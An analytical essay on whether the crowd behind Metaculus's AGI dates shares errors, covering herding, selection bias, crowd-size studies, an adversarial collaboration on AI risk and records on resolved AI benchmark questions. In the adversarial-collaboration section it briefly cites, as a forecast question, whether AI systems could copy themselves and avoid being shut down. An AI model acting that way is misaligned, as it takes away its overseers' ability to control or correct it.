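The average of 1,900 forecasts is typically off by less than three months if the errors are independent, but by about seven years if the correlation between them is 0.5. In the second case, the last 1,800 people barely improve the average. Metaculus takes a weighted median rather than a simple average, and there seems to be no published estimate of the correlation on the AGI questions, so the table illustrates the effect of correlated errors but doesn't estimate its size on Metaculus.

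A shared error doesn't show up in the spread of the forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, each person's error has a shared part and a private part, each with a standard deviation of about seven years. Because the spread reflects only the private part, someone might divide seven years by the square root of 1,900 and conclude that the average is accurate to within two months, when it would typically miss by about seven years.

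Agreement alone isn't a sign of error. Astronomers agree on the date of the next solar eclipse because they know how the Moon moves. The AGI forecasters may also agree because they know something that other people don't. The dispute is over whether they share such knowledge or only an outlook, a general expectation that AI will advance quickly.

### How forecasters come to share errors

The Community Prediction is the most obvious source of shared errors. Metaculus hides it when a question opens, but both AGI questions opened in 2020, so anyone who arrives now can see it. In *Why do Metaculus and Manifold display the community*, a LessWrong user wished the sites would hide it by default, to avoid anchoring on it while practising. Somebody replied that Metaculus already offered this, but only to more experienced accounts. Metaculus no longer mentions that restriction and tells users they can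 hide the prediction in their settings.

Users have some reason to keep the Community Prediction visible. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that someone who always copied it would get a high Baseline Accuracy score, and users tend to forecast closer to it as they gain experience. One forecaster has defended such deference, arguing that knowing when to trust other people's judgement over your own is a skill, and that if copying is a problem, Metaculus should change its scoring rule instead of asking users to hold back. Deferring is sensible for a person who wants to be accurate, but people who copy the median raise the forecaster count without adding information.

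Forecasters also read the same essays and use the same models. According to 80,000 Hours, Eli Lifland, one of the leaders of the Samotsvety team, worked on a forecast for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast gave roughly a 25% chance that "superhuman coders" would arrive in 2027. Lifland has also forecast on Metaculus. Someone who reads the scenario, looks up Samotsvety's dates and then checks the Community Prediction may think they have three independent sources, when all three could include Lifland's judgement. In December 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, so readers who adopt its dates also adopt some of the team's intuitions.

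Who chooses to forecast can also skew the median, even if forecasters don't copy each other or read the same things. Suppose 10,000 people each work out independently when they expect AGI, and half of them say before 2040. If that half are three times as likely as the others to forecast on Metaculus, they will make up three quarters of the forecasters there, and the median forecast will be earlier than the median for all 10,000 people.

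AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AGI researchers can be expected to predict early dates for AGI, because people who choose to work on it presumably tend to think it is achievable. In a collection of published predictions, AGI researchers did give much earlier dates than other AI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that such predictions were probably too early by "roughly decades".

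That estimate rests on very little evidence, since the collection held only 41 statements made after 2000, 13 of them from AGI researchers. AI Impacts also inferred the bias from a gap between groups, without knowing when AGI would arrive. A group that attracts optimists can still be too pessimistic. In 2022, researchers expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judged that it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

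Selection may also affect people outside these communities. One LessWrong commenter accepted that the forum attracts people who predict early dates for AI, but said that many others avoid early dates because they don't want to sound like crackpots. A gap between Metaculus forecasts and other people's doesn't show which side is biased.

### Does a bigger crowd do better?

If forecasters make independent errors, a crowd should become more accurate as it grows, though each newcomer will help less than the last. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested this in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* (2021). He scored the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each of 626 resolved yes-or-no questions that had lasted less than a year. He chose that point to keep late news, which attracts forecasters and reveals the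 answer, from making larger crowds look more accurate.

Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. At that rate, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would cut the score by 0.048, or about a quarter. But the 95% confidence interval for each doubling ran from a 0.026 improvement to a 0.002 worsening, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

Dillon grouped the questions by number of forecasters. Those with 2 to 7 had an average score of 0.196, and those with 91 to 127 had 0.133 (lower is better). The group with the most forecasters, 128 to 181, did slightly worse at 0.150. (The groups contain 825 questions in total, and Dillon doesn't explain the difference from the 626.) Questions with more forecasters may also have been easier. When a commenter named Simon left out questions whose answer already looked nearly certain, almost all of the apparent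 difference in difficulty between popular and unpopular questions disappeared.

To avoid this problem, Dillon followed individual questions as they gained forecasters. On 163 questions with 32 to 90 forecasters, the average Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight, and then more slowly to 0.179 with 32. On 30 busier questions, the average fell from 0.198 with eight forecasters to 0.173 with 90, though not steadily. Some of this improvement may have come from news, since the larger crowds forecast later. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30.

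This levelling off could mean that the forecasters shared an error that more people couldn't remove, or that there was little left to find out. If several events each have a 78% chance of happening, a crowd that forecasts 78% for each can expect an average Brier score of about 0.17 (0.78 × 0.22), because some of the events won't happen, and adding forecasters can't improve that expected score.

### The check for herding

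Dillon also tested the complaint that Metaculus users "herd", meaning that they earn easy points by forecasting near the existing median. If later users did this more than earlier ones, the forecasts would bunch together as more people answered a question. He found that the middle half of the forecasts spanned 22 percentage points when four people had forecast, and 21 points when 8, 16 or 32 had.

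The median also kept moving as more people forecast. It shifted by an average of 11.6 points when a question went from two forecasters to four, then by 9.4, 7.2 and 7.4 points over the next three doublings. If people had drawn their answers independently from an unchanging pool, each shift should have been about 30% smaller than the one before, and the last about 4 points. Herding should have made the last shift smaller still. It was probably larger because of news that came out while questions were open and the extra weight given to recent forecasts.

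Dillon found little evidence of herding, but he noted that there could be some that didn't increase with the number of forecasters. If one person in five copied the median from the start, the middle half of the forecasts would be narrower than it should be, but its width wouldn't change as more people joined. Simon's comment gives some reason to suspect this, because he found that people strongly prefer multiples of five and, even after allowing for that, like to predict the median.

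The check can't detect the other sources of shared error. If everyone read the same essay before making a first forecast, their answers would lean the same way from the start, without moving closer together over time. Dillon also left out questions that lasted more than a year, because he had previously found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them. His result may therefore not apply to the easier AGI question, which is due to stay open for 180 years.

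### An opinion poll?

80,000 Hours suggested that the forecasts come from people who are "unusually into AI". Yarrow Bouchard, who has written many sceptical posts about AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further and has called Metaculus "effectively just an opinion poll". Bouchard also worries about the people who read such forecasts. An early date makes a better story than a late one, so people repeat it more often. Someone who hears about AI mainly from friends and favourite blogs may never learn that most researchers and superforecasters in the big surveys gave later dates. Bouchard has warned effective altruists that they could be in such an echo chamber.

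In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) complained that Metaculus's AI forecast had moved from 2030 to 2033 in a single year, and compared such delays with Elon Musk's yearly promises of a self-driving Tesla. Bouchard calculated in a footnote that the date would reach 2057 by 2033 if it kept slipping by three years per year, but agreed in another footnote that this extrapolation is ridiculous.

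Some slipping is reasonable, because a forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year should move their median one year later for every year that passes without it. A three-year slip is more than that, but one such change is weak evidence of bias, and the date has since moved back to November 2030. A crowd that was simply attached to a belief would probably have moved less in both directions. The forecasters may still have been reacting to the same headlines, so their errors could also be correlated. One commenter on the post agreed with Bouchard that effective altruists expect AGI too soon, but thought the evidence was too circumstantial to justify such confidence.

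Metaculus replies to the poll comparison that its forecasters build up a record, but that record applies only indirectly to AGI because neither AGI question has resolved. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, staff member Sylvain Chevalier writes that forecasts should be calibrated, hard to manipulate and accurate, and that accuracy means little until someone asks "accurate compared to what other forecast?" *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.210 on resolved AI questions, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Calling the site's shorter-term AI forecasts an opinion poll is therefore too dismissive, though 0.210 isn't an impressive score.

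Bouchard doubts that anyone can predict when scientists will make a basic discovery, and so wouldn't be satisfied by different forecasters and would hardly trust a prediction market more. A forecaster at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's research, gave the good answer that if nobody can forecast AGI, nobody should be very confident that it is far away either. Bouchard has put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, but concedes that this number is a guess like any other.

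The same forecaster objected to treating judgemental forecasting as a peculiarity of the rationalists. The forecaster pointed out that Tetlock began the research behind it when Yudkowsky was still a child, and that some of Good Judgment's paid questions are clearly commercial and of no interest to effective altruists. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the people who now use it to forecast AGI think independently. Rationalists could share a mistake even when using a method they didn't invent. Bouchard also asked how much research supports forecasts of technology more than five years ahead. The geopolitical tournaments can't settle that, because most of their questions resolved much sooner.

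### Do enthusiasts know more?

80,000 Hours listed the Metaculus forecasters' interest in AI as a strength, but also listed as a weakness that they seem to be selected for it. Both could be right, because people who follow AI closely are more likely to know what the newest systems can do, but also more likely to have started following AI because they expected a lot from it.

The best evidence for the enthusiasts is Todd's finding that AI experts underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters and the public did. If Metaculus users resemble those experts, their early dates may reflect things that other people haven't noticed. But Samotsvety, a rival team, guessed that few of Metaculus's AI forecasters had read much about the subject. That guess isn't based on a survey. If it's about right, though, most of those forecasters are enthusiastic about AI but don't have much expertise in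 it.

People who know a lot about AI can also make the same errors. If 100 people each spent a month studying the same chart of AI progress, they would probably forecast better than a newcomer, but their errors could become more correlated, because a misleading chart would mislead all of them.

### Can sceptics correct the crowd?

Anyone who thinks the crowd is wrong can join it, and Metaculus rewards people who disagree with the crowd and turn out to be right. This works well on questions that resolve soon. The Peer score takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average logarithm for everyone else, and multiplies the result by 100. Suppose a question asks whether an AI will pass some test by the end of next year, and one sceptic says 10% throughout while everyone else says 40%. If no AI passes, the sceptic gains 100 × ln(0.9/0.6),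 or about 41 points. If one does, the sceptic loses about 139. On questions like this, a sceptic whose 10% is correct would gain about 23 points on average.

On the AGI questions, a sceptic who is right has to wait for AGI to arrive before Metaculus can score the forecast. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2030 and another expects it in 2090. If it arrives in 2030, Metaculus can score both that year, and the first person gets the better score. If it doesn't, the question stays open, and the second person may well die before getting any credit. Under the medal rules described earlier, the wait for a medal is even longer.

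Because Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight, a few dozen determined sceptics who don't care about points could probably move the median in an afternoon. A defender of Metaculus could take their failure to do so as a sign that few people disagree strongly. But a few dozen determined enthusiasts could move it too, which conflicts with Chevalier's wish for forecasts that are hard to manipulate.

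Many sceptics have no reason to take part. Bouchard thinks that guesses about AGI have very little value and may even do harm, and gave a number only because that seemed the one way to join the conversation among effective altruists. Someone who thinks this is unlikely to draw a probability curve on Metaculus and reaffirm it every month. People who believe that AGI is unforecastable probably expect it later than the average Metaculus user, so their absence makes the median earlier. Nobody has excluded them, and better prizes might not attract them.

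### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion could correct a shared outlook if people who disagree gave each other evidence they hadn't considered. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a serious attempt at this. The participants in this 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, mentioned earlier, were 11 people who were very concerned about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned experts. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

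For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

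Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the remaining gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But a reader of the study noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first claim in the concerned group's own summary, which was that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organization such as METR would show that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to even a top question to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated a typical pair.

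| Forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| One of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people intellectually in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups agreed almost exactly on whether it would arrive this century, but their estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main influence on events differed by 405 years.

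Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of this to differences in worldview. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. A commenter objected that trusting such arguments reflects a worldview only if the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects. If its members accept them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they like.

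Two other results suggest that the outcome wasn't a fluke. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also barely changed each other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. People are hard to persuade on subjects other than AI, too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

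Forecasters could keep disagreeing for years without anyone reasoning badly if they started with different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that perfectly rational people can't continue to disagree if they start with the same beliefs, all know each other's current probabilities and know that they are all rational. Real forecasters don't meet all of these conditions, probably because they start with different beliefs.

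The study is limited evidence about Metaculus. The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, and less committed people might have changed their views more. The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, so people with opposed outlooks on catastrophe needn't forecast very different AGI dates. Their median dates could still be decades apart, since a 90% chance by 2100 is consistent with a median of either 2035 or 2065.

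But if 80 hours of organised argument moved people so little, the comments under a Metaculus question are unlikely to move them much more. The median would then depend heavily on which outlook was already more common among active forecasters. A crowd with a clear majority of concerned people might put the year when AI replaces humans as the main force at 2050, while one with a clear majority of sceptics could put it centuries later.

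The study also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Treating respected colleagues' opinions as evidence is reasonable, but if each forecaster waits for the others to change their minds first, a shared mistake can last a long time.

### How to tell knowledge from outlook

Metaculus could start by measuring how much people copy the Community Prediction, by hiding it from a random half of those who open an AGI question for the first time. If their dates varied much more than the other half's, copying would explain part of the agreement. On new questions, Metaculus could also compare the last forecasts made before it reveals the Community Prediction with the first ones made afterwards, though news in between might affect the result.

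Such tests wouldn't show whether the forecasters who don't copy share knowledge or an outlook. Someone would have to look at resolved questions to find that out.

| What to examine | Expected if they share knowledge | Expected if they share an outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast dates for AI milestones that have since been reached or missed | too early about as often as too late | mostly too early |
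| AI questions on which enthusiasm favours no answer, such as which company will lead a ranking | AGI forecasters beat other users | AGI forecasters do no better |
| AI questions on which enthusiasm favours the wrong answer | AGI forecasters resist it | AGI forecasters get these wrong more than other users |

The first test needs a fair number of questions. If a crowd is equally likely to predict a milestone too early or too late, and its errors are independent, the chance that it will be too early on at least 28 of 40 milestones is a little under 1%. But AI milestones from the same few years depend on the same few companies and models, so 40 of them provide less evidence than 40 independent questions would. One unexpectedly good model could make the crowd's predictions too late on a dozen questions at once.

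Estimating the correlation would require each person's forecasts across many questions, to see whether the same people miss in the same direction. Dillon didn't have access to individual forecasts. Simon drew random samples from the published distribution of forecasts on each question, which is enough to study crowd size but can't link one person's mistakes across questions. Metaculus has the data to estimate the correlation. If it also asked forecasters what they had read and whether they considered themselves rationalists or effective altruists, it could check whether errors were more similar within those communities than outside them.

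Most of the short-term questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's study will resolve in 2030. The answers should show whether the concerned group or the sceptics better understood the near future of AI, although Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that would reveal about 2100. Metaculus's October 2026 forecast gives a roughly even chance that the harder AGI question will resolve by the end of 2030.

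## Does an unrepresentative crowd forecast AI less accurately?

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but Metaculus users have also forecast many smaller AI questions that now have answers. They beat chance on those questions, though their accuracy was below the site's average. Analysts haven't found that they consistently overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters and AI researchers, whom organisers chose far more carefully, have often underestimated it.

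### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, three Metaculus employees (Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred) scored the site's forecasts on all its resolved AI questions. Metaculus had an interest in the result because a critic had just called its yes-or-no forecasts about AI "near chance". There were 64 yes-or-no questions, which 2,052 users had answered, and 88 questions about a number or date, which 1,114 users had answered.

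They used the Brier score for the yes-or-no questions and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the others. The CRPS treats a forecaster's probability curve as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the answer be below 10, below 11 and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Number and date questions (CRPS) |
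|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is the score of someone who answers 50% on every yes-or-no question and spreads probability evenly over the range on every other question. The critic had calculated a worse score of 0.237 for the Community Prediction from a smaller set of questions.

The staff also simulated the effect of luck and found that even if the Community Prediction had been perfectly calibrated, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair response to the claim that its score was near chance, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so it probably understated how much luck could matter.

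Answering 50% on every question is also an easy baseline to beat. If three in ten of these questions resolved "yes", a person who knew only that could answer 30% every time and score 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), almost the same as the Community Prediction. The result for questions about numbers and dates is more convincing, because when the staff resampled those questions, they estimated that the probability of a score as bad as the baseline was under 0.1%.

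The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by skill, was clearly more accurate on yes-or-no questions but slightly less accurate on numbers and dates. It also pushed forecasts towards the extremes, which may explain the difference. The answers to the AGI questions are dates, so these results give no reason to think skill-weighting would improve the AGI forecasts.

A commenter pointed out the "obvious conflict of interest" and asked whether others could reproduce the analysis. One of the Metaculus researchers replied that the data were publicly accessible and offered to send the code.

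### Looking for a lean

If enthusiasm for AI biases the crowd, its errors should mostly run in one direction. A Brier score can't show this, because squaring the error removes its sign. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on the errors of AI forecasters, uses a simple alternative. For each yes-or-no question *i*, the signed error is

*e*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An average well above or below zero is a sign of bias. The three language models in the paper had averages between +0.07 and +0.14, so they gave events too high a probability. The results table has no such average for the Community Prediction, though it shows that the crowd was far more accurate overall.

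An analyst using this test on AI questions would first rephrase them so that "yes" always meant more progress. Suppose the crowd gives 60% to each of ten questions. If four of the events happen, the average signed error is +0.2, meaning the crowd expected too much progress, while if eight happen, it is −0.2, meaning the crowd expected too little.

Ten questions would be far too few in practice. For forecasts in the middle of the range, each outcome typically has a variance of about 0.2. The standard error of the average over 64 independent questions is then √(0.2/64), or 0.056, so a bias would have to reach about 11 percentage points before the analyst could rule out luck at the usual 95% level. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the 64 questions provide only as much information as about nine independent ones, and the bias would have to reach about 30 points.

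Looking only at resolved questions can make a crowd's date forecasts seem too late. Suppose a crowd gives each of 40 milestones a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and ten of them do, which is exactly the number it expected. Only those ten questions have resolved, and all ten milestones arrived before the crowd's median date. Somebody who looked only at those questions would conclude that the crowd had forecast too late every time. The fair comparison is between the number of milestones the crowd expected by now and the number that have arrived.

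### Which way Metaculus's errors ran

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for such a bias in 111 questions with prize money. His analysis was independent of Metaculus but not of its funder, Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the questions and published the analysis. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

For each question, he checked how much of the final Metaculus Prediction's probability lay below the actual result. If 90% did, AI had advanced more than the forecasters expected. Over many unbiased and well-calibrated forecasts, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

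Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence that they weren't. But the forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but not by enough to rule out chance.

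General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain this pattern well, since enthusiasts should have overestimated progress on the benchmarks too. Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. He also saw problems with that idea, because the supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations and the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

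When the forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be much too optimistic. Results fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Prieto concluded that the forecasters had only narrowly beaten chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all the site's number and date questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero.

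That sounds worse than the CRPS that Metaculus reported, although the two analyses covered some of the same questions. The choice of score probably explains part of the difference. The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual answer and can get arbitrarily bad, while the CRPS gives partial credit for being close. One of the Metaculus researchers noted in the comments that the site's worst number and date forecasts about AI had been overconfident, which the log score penalizes much more harshly than the CRPS does.

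Two other sets of questions gave similar results on bias. Prieto summarised a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. He also examined 34 questions from a separate series that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for some of its top forecasters and some AI safety experts. This group was unrepresentative, but he found no bias in their forecasts. They averaged a log score of 1.77 on the 11 questions that asked for a number or date. That score is higher than the tournament's, but the questions may have been easier, so it doesn't show that they were better forecasters. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people who worry about AI forecast it badly.

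The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most.

All of this evidence is at least three years old. No one seems to have published an analysis of the direction of Metaculus's errors on AI questions that resolved in 2025 or 2026, and many of the forecasters may have changed by then.

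### The survey on AI in 2025

A survey of a similar crowd partly fills that gap. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027.

The 421 respondents came mainly through posts on X and the AI Digest's newsletter. Of these, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

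These people probably resemble Metaculus's AGI forecasters in some ways. They also chose to take part, and their median date was close to Metaculus's February 2025 forecast of April 2030, although theirs was for a more demanding kind of AI. Peter Wildeford, one of Metaculus's best-known forecasters, came 14th. But they seem to have been more worried than Metaculus users, who in 2022 put the chance of a somewhat different AI catastrophe at about 4%.

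| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
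| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks, too low on another two and too high on one. They also expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. Epoch AI thought the respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else in the world, yet people usually suspect enthusiasts of forecasting too high, not too low. The respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of three, perhaps because they assumed that other people would come to share their concern.

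Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average signed error was −0.48, a large error towards too little progress, but the three outcomes were not independent because they depended on the same company and largely on the same models.

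People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the five benchmarks, the earlier group had a mean accuracy score of −0.014 and the later group +0.059 (higher is better), on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. This small difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

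However, the later group was not very sceptical. Since 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, most of those who said "after 2030" meant the 2030s. The comparison therefore shows almost nothing about how well someone who expected AGI in 2070 would have forecast.

The timing of people's answers may have mattered as much as their outlook. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low, and afterwards it was about 10% too high.

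### How the other groups did

In 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast for when AI could write simple Python code from about 2027 to 2025, but 80,000 Hours thought AI could perhaps already do it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on that year's survey, warns that the respondents are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse. 80,000 Hours reported that their forecasts of growth in the computing power used to train AI had already proved wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

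| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A newer panel has been too cautious as well. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the institute, concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress. A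 reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, which makes the gap between 14% and 33% about three problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

A second result supports the same conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, while LEAP's spring 2026 survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3 hours 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

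Leaders of AI companies have the most obvious reasons to exaggerate, and 80,000 Hours judged that they had been too optimistic. But it also judged that they were among the most accurate about recent progress.

These failures are evidence against the assumption that a group recruited more carefully, or less enthusiastic about AI, will forecast it better. They don't prove that superforecasters and academics will always underestimate AI progress, because nearly all the failures come from a few years when language models were unexpectedly good. The same people's forecasts could prove accurate if progress slowed for a long time.

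A crowd that resembled the public would probably do even worse. The 2022 tournament included a comparison sample of educated members of the public. On the 38 questions that have resolved so far, they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue, did at least as well as the individual superforecasters and experts.

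### Why a general score is a poor guide to AI

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over those 38 questions, even though experts had given the AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The questions also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and experts were further off on some of these. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A reader couldn't tell from the overall scores alone which group to trust on AI.

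Metaculus's overall score also overstates the accuracy of its AI forecasts. Its Community Prediction had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.108 across yes-or-no questions that resolved in 2021, and 0.207 on the AI questions. This would be true even if AI questions are simply harder, as Metaculus suspected.

Metaculus counted questions on funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields as AI questions, and acknowledged that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular one. The forecasters may also differ between questions. The 69 questions that Prieto studied had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, while the AGI questions have over 1,800, so most of the accounts behind the AGI dates can't have contributed to any given one of the 69.

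### Why next year's forecasts say little about AGI

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards machines that can do everything people do, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

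Short-term results can still slightly favour one view over another. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2030 and gives a 60% chance that AI will pass some test next year, while another expects AGI in 2060 and gives 50%. If AI passes, a reader who had thought them equally credible should now favour the first by 60 to 50, or about 55% to 45%. Ten independent results like this would raise the reader's confidence in the first person to 86%. If the ten results depended so much on the same few models that they provided only as much evidence as two independent ones, it would rise only to 59%.

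The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to test whether short-term accuracy was linked to long-term views. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants were about as worried as the rest. The test didn't cover AGI dates, but it shows that identifying the best short-term forecasters may not settle a long-term disagreement.

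Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between forecasts made less than a year ahead and those made about two years ahead. This is mildly reassuring for questions about 2028, but it offers much less support for a date such as November 2030, and hardly any for dates after 2041, to which Metaculus gave a quarter of the probability in August 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, so that the best performers' forecasts could count for more. It treats the use of these track records for long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

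The record on benchmarks is probably the most relevant to Metaculus's AGI dates, because most of the conditions in both AGI questions are tests. Metaculus forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, which if anything suggests that the AGI dates are too late. But the harder question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, and none of these studies measured how well anyone forecasts that.
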